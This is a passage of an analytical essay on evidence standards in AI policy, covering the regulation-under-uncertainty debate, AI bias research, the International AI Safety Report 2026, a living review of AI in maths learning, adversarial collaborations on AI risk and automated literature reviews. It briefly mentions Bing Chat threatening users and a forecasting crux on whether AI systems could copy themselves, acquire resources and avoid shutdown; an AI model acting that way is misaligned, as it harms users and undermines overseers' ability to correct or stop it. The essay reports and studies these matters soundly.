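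Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how developers work. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because these produce information.

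They argue that the existing evidence is skewed in several ways. Companies disclose selectively. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Some harms are also easier to measure than others, so researchers can readily catch a model insulting an ethnic group but may miss subtler associations. Unprecedented harms leave no record, as with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which flew nine successful missions before the one that killed its crew. And researchers from a few countries may overlook problems elsewhere, such as caste in India. If policymakers act only on existing evidence, they will neglect the risks it covers badly.

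Companies also have a legal reason not to collect the missing evidence. Casper and colleagues quote advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a dangerous design could later help an opposing lawyer. They therefore propose 15 process goals, including registration of powerful models, outside risk assessments, whistleblower protections and incident reports. By their count in February 2025, the European Union fully met nine of the 15, while the United States and the United Kingdom met one each, by having a government AI institute.

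The best argument for requiring evidence before regulating AI is that rules can also do harm. A ban based on a mistaken forecast may block useful products and stay in force after people recognise the mistake. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, whom Casper and colleagues quote, want a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policies. The investor Martin Casado asks policymakers to establish the marginal risk, or what AI adds to the dangers of existing computer systems. Uplift trials measure this by giving the control group internet access. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are meaningless because there are no past cases to calibrate them against.

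The two camps agree on more than their slogans suggest. Bommasani's group also supports a registry, evaluations and incident reports, but doesn't say what regulators should do about them. Casper and colleagues report that five of the group's 17 authors had undisclosed company affiliations, including a vice president at Meta and founders of AI firms. The group should have disclosed these affiliations, but they don't make its argument wrong.

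Neither position compares the harm a rule would do with the harm it would prevent. Suppose a rule does society 10 units of harm and would prevent 100 units if a risk is real. The rule is worth having once the chance that the risk is real exceeds 10%, so waiting for near-certainty would be a serious mistake. If it would prevent only 12 units, the chance has to exceed about 83%. Casper and colleagues call the downside of a registration rule "practically negligible" beside the risks of AI, but the right comparison is with the part of those risks that registration would remove, which they don't estimate.

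Their choice of historical cases is also selective. They compare demands for more evidence about AI with similar demands in disputes over tobacco, climate change, acid rain and the ozone layer, where the danger turned out to be real. To learn how often a call for more evidence is a delaying tactic, one would also need cases where people asked for evidence and the feared harm never came. A skewed record could also either understate or overstate the danger. Companies may hide dangers, but donors worried about catastrophe may pay for more evidence of danger than of safety. Hiscott adds that company leaders may exaggerate risks to look like the only people who can manage them.

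Demanding evidence before acting fails for different reasons. Companies hold much of the data needed to measure marginal risk, and many governments don't require them to share it. It is also unclear how much evidence would be enough. Bommasani and colleagues set four milestones, including a classification of risks and research on marginal risk, but Casper and colleagues object that nobody could tell when policymakers had reached them. Direct evidence of harm from an unprecedented catastrophe would come only once it happened. Nobody can justifiably call the probability of such an event low without being able to calibrate it.

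### AI discrimination: what each side left out

One policy dispute in 2025 was whether discrimination by AI systems justifies new rules. Commenting on the second Trump administration's priorities, Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford University centre on geopolitics and technology, called such rules "a solution in search of a problem" and said there had been no "massive evidence" of AI discrimination. Hiscott's essay, published that April, lists bias and discrimination among the risks that people wrongly dismiss for lack of proof.

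Helberg's remark, as Casper and colleagues quote it, is only two sentences long and cites no study, but it does not mention a large body of research on AI bias. In *Whose fairness?*, Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026) collected 692 papers on the subject, of which 504 had appeared by the end of 2024. One well-known analysis found that COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to predict reoffending, overestimated the risk for Black defendants compared with white defendants who had similar profiles, though the program's developer disputed the analysis. Casper and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 which found that language models trained not to insult groups of people still described them in subtly biased ways.

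Hiscott's essay cites a 2022 paper in which a model that rates the sentiment of a text was sensitive to regional, religious and caste identities in India, and it relies on the figures on industry influence discussed above. It leaves out *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020), which confirmed that industry papers receive more citations but found that they do discuss the social side of technology. That result counts against the essay's suggestion that a research community with close ties to industry overlooks harm.

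The number of papers on bias can also be misleading. Nearly half of the papers in Shrestha's set are about general ways to define, measure or reduce bias, and they aren't evidence that a hiring program rejected someone because of race. A few papers also get most of the citations, with a mean of 93.5 and a median of 9, and authors based in the United States led 48.7% of the papers. Strauss and colleagues found only about 21 papers on commercial uses such as hiring and advertising among some 5,100 on generative AI. Helberg could have said, with better support, that few studies measure discrimination by systems in everyday use. Casper and colleagues could answer that the companies running those systems hold the records needed to measure it.

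## Reviews and experiments designed to settle disputes

In most of the disputes described so far, each side chose its own evidence. One remedy is to have people who disagree write a report together. Governments asked for such a report at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England. Bengio, Clare and colleagues published its second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in February 2026.

Several contributors have criticised one another's work or positions. The writing group includes Stephen Casper and Rishi Bommasani, who disagree about how much evidence regulators should wait for. It also includes Elizabeth Seger, whose paper on open models was audited by 1a3orn, and Sayash Kapoor. Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser, argued that estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are meaningless. A panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations commented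 on a draft, as did civil society groups and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI.

### An expert report for governments

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, uses evidence published before December 2025. A summary by the think tank BISI counts 1,451 references in the report's 220 pages. The report's account of its process covers who wrote and checked it, but not how they searched for studies. The writers considered every reviewer's comments and adopted those they thought appropriate. This makes the report a very large narrative review.

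Systematic reviews would work better for single questions within the report, wherever enough experiments exist, than for the report as a whole. The report covers subjects as different as cyberattacks, jobs and loss of control over AI systems, and for some of these the evidence consists of modelling exercises and theoretical arguments, which reviewers cannot pool.

The first edition, in January 2025, covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts. The second omits them to concentrate on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems, and is meant to complement broader assessments such as those of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. The narrower focus is defensible given how uncertain these risks are, but it excludes much of what AI ethics researchers study, so the report can't show where the two communities agree on those subjects.

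Where experts disagree, Bengio and colleagues describe the positions without choosing between them. On jobs, they write that some economists expect new work to replace what AI takes over, while others think widespread automation could greatly reduce employment and wages. They add that early evidence shows no effect on overall employment but some signs of lower demand for early-career workers in occupations such as writing. The summary doesn't include how many economists hold each view or what findings would change their minds. According to a disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent any individual contributor's views, so readers can't tell who disagreed with which claims.

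The executive summary mostly expresses confidence in words rather than numbers. For example, it describes AI as "likely" to automate many cognitive tasks and calls it "plausible" that progress could slow, continue or accelerate by 2030. Such words make it easier for writers to agree on a text, because one who thinks something has a 60% chance and one who thinks it has a 95% chance can both accept "likely". They also hide how much the writers disagree. The second edition partly corrects this by adding forecasts made with the Forecasting Research Institute and four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development.

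Some of the summary's statements are easy to read as stronger than they are. It reports that companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. That statement describes the companies' uncertainty and does not estimate how much the models would help. The summary also reports that an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software in one competition, but not how many a human team would have found.

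The report was also soon out of date. The two biology trials with novices came out the same month as the report, too late for its writers to use. The summary's statement that AI-generated content "can be as effective as" human writing at changing beliefs fits the older persuasion studies, but later in 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than elite debaters in live text conversations.

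BISI describes the report as the work of more than 100 expert authors. According to the report's section on its process, a team of more than 30 people wrote it with guidance from more than 100 experts, although the introduction does not clearly separate the two groups. The difference matters because the national nominees gave only technical feedback, and a reader could easily assume that 30 governments had endorsed the conclusions.

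### A review that changes every two months

Reviewers can publish much more often if they keep to one narrow question. In a living review, they repeat the same search at regular intervals and publish each update as a new version. *LLAMA LIMA*, by Anselm Strohmaier and colleagues at the University of Education Freiburg, is a living review of experiments on learning mathematics with generative AI. The team searches every two months and publishes the results the following month. Two people code each study independently. If a study looks untrustworthy, for example because it cites papers that don't exist, the team asks its authors for an explanation and excludes the study if it receives none.

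The first version, from January 2026, combined 15 studies and found an average effect of g = 0.31. The average later rose, then fell slightly in the latest version.

| Version | Studies | Effects | Average g | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 27 | 62 | 0.49 | 0.24 to 0.75 |
| 5 (September 2026) | 34 | 69 | 0.57 | 0.36 to 0.79 |
| 6 (November 2026) | 37 | 74 | 0.52 | 0.32 to 0.72 |

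Not all of this movement came from new experiments. In version 5, the team began comparing each AI group only with the control group whose activities were most similar, which removed three effects. One of the studies added in that version had been eligible earlier, but its author had only just supplied the missing numbers. In version 6, the team dropped one study because they had coded its control group wrongly, and another after someone told them that it reported a different team's data without acknowledgement.

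A conventional review has no such routine for corrections. Strohmaier and colleagues point out that Bartoš and his coauthors posted their re-analysis of Wang and Fan's ChatGPT data six days after the original article appeared, but the journal took almost a year to retract the original. Readers kept citing it in the meantime.

In both of the last two versions, the test for publication bias lowered the probability that bias is present from a starting value of 50% to 27%, which is weak evidence that bias is absent. The corrected average was 0.52 in version 5 and 0.50 in version 6, with a lower limit of 0.00 each time. By contrast, *LLAMA LIMA* cites a 2026 review by Boolzen and colleagues of 49 studies in science and mathematics, four of them in mathematics, which found a corrected average of only 0.076.

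The list of studies in version 6 gives more reason for caution than the test does. Twelve of the 37 studies found effects above 1, and all twelve had fewer than 200 participants. The two largest studies, with 1,628 and 943 participants, found effects of 0.15 and 0.03. Weighting each study by its number of participants would give an average of about 0.32, well below 0.52. Missing small studies with poor results could explain why the small studies found larger effects, but so could differences in teaching. In eleven of the twelve studies with effects above 1, AI supplemented a teacher's lessons, whereas students in the 943-participant study used it on their own. But AI also supplemented a teacher in the 1,628-participant study, so differences in teaching can't fully explain the pattern.

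Frequent updates also raise the risk of false positives. If an analyst tests a useless treatment at the usual 5% level after each of five equal batches of data, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14%. Strohmaier and colleagues therefore use Bayesian methods, in which the analyst updates a probability as evidence arrives instead of repeating a pass-or-fail test. Early findings can still fade. In September, studies using 2025 technology had an average effect of 0.89, compared with about 0.4 for older systems, and the team suggested that AI's potential to help might be growing. Their abstract called the evidence for this "moderate", although the Bayes factor of 2.7 was below their threshold of 3. By November they considered the evidence inconclusive.

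The finding that AI has a larger effect when it supplements teaching than when it replaces the teacher has held up better. In version 5, the average effects were 0.88 and 0.08 respectively, a gap of 0.80. In version 6 the gap was 0.58, and the evidence for it remained strong. But AI replaced the teacher in only five of the version 5 studies, and nobody assigned studies to one arrangement or the other. The latest version tests 13 moderators on 37 studies, so some of the other apparent patterns will probably not hold up.

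Living reviews also create an opportunity for selective citation. Someone could accurately cite *LLAMA LIMA* for an effect of 0.31 or 0.57, depending on the version. The team asks people to include the version number, which lets readers check whether a newer one exists. The team searches only for English-language journal articles, book chapters, conference papers and preprints under peer review, so repeated searches would still miss a dissertation with a null result.

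### Opponents who agree on a test

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents plan a study together and agree beforehand what each possible result would mean. Expert reports and living reviews don't require people to commit to what would change their minds. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman championed adversarial collaboration and used it on his own work. He and the economist Angus Deaton had found that day-to-day happiness stopped rising above a certain income, while Matthew Killingsworth had found that it kept rising. In 2023 Kahneman and Killingsworth re-analysed the data with Barbara Mellers and found that the levelling off occurred only among the least happy people. They could settle the dispute because they accepted the same data as a fair test.

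For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The concerned group, made up of experts in AI and related fields, gave a median estimate of a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, by 2100. The sceptics, who were mainly superforecasters, gave a median estimate of 0.12%.

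The participants looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their estimates for 2100. Good cruxes are hard to find, as an invented example shows. Suppose a concerned expert whose estimate is 20% and a sceptic whose estimate is 0.12% consider a planned test of whether AI systems can evade human control. The expert gives a worrying result a 40% chance, and would move to 26% after one or to 16% after a reassuring result. The sceptic gives a worrying result a 1% chance, and would move to 1% after one or to about 0.11% after a reassuring result.

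Neither can expect their own estimate to change on average. The expert's possible estimates, for example, average out at today's figure (0.4 × 26 + 0.6 × 16 = 20). But each expects the other's estimate to move, so the sceptic expects the gap of about 20 points to shrink to about 16, while the expert expects it to shrink only to about 19.5. A worrying result would widen the gap to 25 points, so a test that both sides consider important can drive them further apart.

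Neither group in the real project moved much towards the other. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar organisation would find, before 2030, that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants' answers implied that learning the answer to this question would narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by about one percentage point.

The project's researchers found little sign that the gap arose because participants had failed to engage with or understand each other's arguments. Different expectations about the next few years also explained little of it. The groups differed much more about what would happen later in the century and how readily to believe in dramatic change. They were closer on the broader question of whether AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years. The sceptics' median probability was 30%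 and the concerned group's was 40%. Part of the dispute was therefore about when harm might come and how extreme it would be.

The project had 22 participants, so it can't show how AI experts or forecasters in general would respond. Profession and opinion also overlapped almost completely, because the concerned participants were subject experts and most of the sceptics were generalists. The project still found that a test due by 2030 would settle very little of this dispute, a result that a pooled average would have hidden.

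Many narrower disputes about AI are more promising to test because an experiment can settle them within months. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues came close to an adversarial collaboration because forecasters recorded predictions of its result, which then changed some people's views.

Opponents could also agree in advance how to read a result that falls between their predictions. Suppose one team predicts that telling people whether their answers were right will raise human–AI synergy by 0.3, another predicts no change, and each allows a standard deviation of 0.1 around its prediction. If their joint experiment finds a gain of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.1, the result fits the first prediction about twice as well as the second. Halving the standard error would take four times as many participants, and the same gain would still fit the first prediction only about three times as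 well. A reader who considered the two predictions equally likely beforehand would then give the first a 77% chance of being right. To settle the dispute, the teams would need sharper predictions or a task on which their predictions differ more.

### Software that conducts the review

All these designs take a lot of experts' time. Taherinezhad and colleagues cite estimates that a systematic review often takes more than 1,000 hours of work and may take over a year. The preprint server arXiv received 40,363 papers in September 2026, about twice the monthly number two years earlier. A review based on a year-old search may be missing many of the most important studies.

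AutoSynthesis uses language models for the whole review process. After the user types a question, the software writes a review protocol and search queries, searches several scientific databases, and screens titles and abstracts. It then obtains the full papers, decides which are eligible, and identifies the separate studies within each paper. Next it extracts the statistics, checks them against the source, discards results that don't bear on the question, and converts the rest to Hedges' g. Finally it calculates a random-effects average, tests for publication bias, rates each study's risk of bias, and writes a report in the PRISMA format. It records every decision, so a person can see why it excluded a particular paper.

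To check AutoSynthesis, Taherinezhad and colleagues gave it the question from Hölbling's review, whether language models are more persuasive than people. It retrieved 28 records, kept 25 after reading titles and abstracts, judged 19 eligible and used 8 studies. The human reviewers had found 112 records after removing duplicates and used 7 studies.

The software recovered five of the human reviewers' seven studies. Of the other two, it failed to find one and could not obtain a PDF of the other. It also included three additional studies. One had appeared after the human search ended, and one was a preprint on a site the human reviewers had not searched. The third measured whether people preferred messages written by AI, not whether the messages persuaded them. Taherinezhad and colleagues also give a corrected score of six studies recovered out of seven, presumably by counting the one with the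 missing PDF, but that study did not contribute to the average.

The automated review's average was 0.143 (0.059 to 0.226), against 0.020 (−0.048 to 0.093) in the human review. Taherinezhad and colleagues write that the two estimates "overlapped to a large extent" and suggest broadly similar conclusions. The intervals overlap only from 0.059 to 0.093, which is about a fifth of the automated review's interval and a quarter of the human review's. A person reading the two abstracts would think they disagreed, because the human review found no clear difference in persuasiveness between AI and people, while the automated one found that AI was more persuasive.

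Taherinezhad and colleagues justify their view with a tolerance of 0.20, which earlier researchers used to judge whether a re-analysis matched the original. Around an estimate of 0.020, any result from −0.18 to 0.22 falls within that tolerance, so even a finding that people clearly out-persuade AI would count as agreement. The tolerance may suit a literature with an average effect of 0.8, but it is too loose when the dispute is over whether a small effect exists.

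The two reviews also reported different values for the same studies. Across the seven effects that Taherinezhad and colleagues could match, the software's values and the human reviewers' had a correlation of 0.69, and the fitted line had a slope of 1.62 (perfect agreement would give 1). They attribute the differences between the reviews mainly to the search, but these figures suggest that extraction mattered too. Seven effects are too few to estimate how often the software errs, and Jansen and colleagues (2025) found that language models extract study data with uneven accuracy.

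The human reviewers may also have been wrong in some cases, perhaps including the quiz study with Claude described earlier. To find out who was right, someone who knows neither set of answers would have to extract the numbers from the papers again. The answers are also harder to compare because the software was asked about "non-LLM or human-authored control messages", a broader category than human persuaders.

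The eight studies supplied 20 effects. If the software treated these as independent when pooling them, its interval is too narrow, for the reason given in the section on human–AI teams. The automated estimate is therefore more useful for prompting a recheck of the human review than for replacing it. Taherinezhad and colleagues don't claim that the software can replace expert reviewers, and would leave people to frame the question and set the rules for including studies.

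### Missing null results

An automated system that extracted every number perfectly would still miss the same unpublished studies as a human reviewer using the same databases. Close agreement between the two is therefore not evidence that either has avoided publication bias.

The problem may be worse for AI systems that also propose and judge research. Chauhan, in *Dead Science Walking* (2026), estimates the gap left by missing null results at about 0.60 in drug discovery, 0.56 in psychology and 0.35 in cancer biology. An AI research system that retrieves papers, generates ideas from them and evaluates those ideas could widen the gap at each stage. Chauhan estimates that the three stages together multiply the distortion by 2.18, equivalent to a factor of about 1.3 per stage.

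These are first-order estimates, and Chauhan presents the factor as an aid to reasoning. The factor can't apply literally everywhere. A difference between two proportions can't exceed 1, for example, but multiplying a gap of 0.60 by 2.18 gives 1.31. The three stages might also overlap, since an evaluator trained on the same papers as the generator may repeat the generator's mistakes. A direct test would give a research system two versions of a literature, one complete and one without its null results, and compare the system's recommendations. Drug trials would suit this test, because the FDA's files include results that the journals left out.

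Chauhan proposes databases of null results for training AI systems, evaluations that take retractions into account, and compulsory disclosure of training data. A check for retractions is the easiest of these to add to automated reviews, and it matters, since Wang and Fan's set of 51 papers included a retracted article. Null results are harder to supply because someone has to record them first. Where researchers register their studies in advance, software could regularly list the registered studies with no published results and ask the researchers for them. Most classroom experiments with chatbots have no such register, so a faster search would not find the unrecorded ones.
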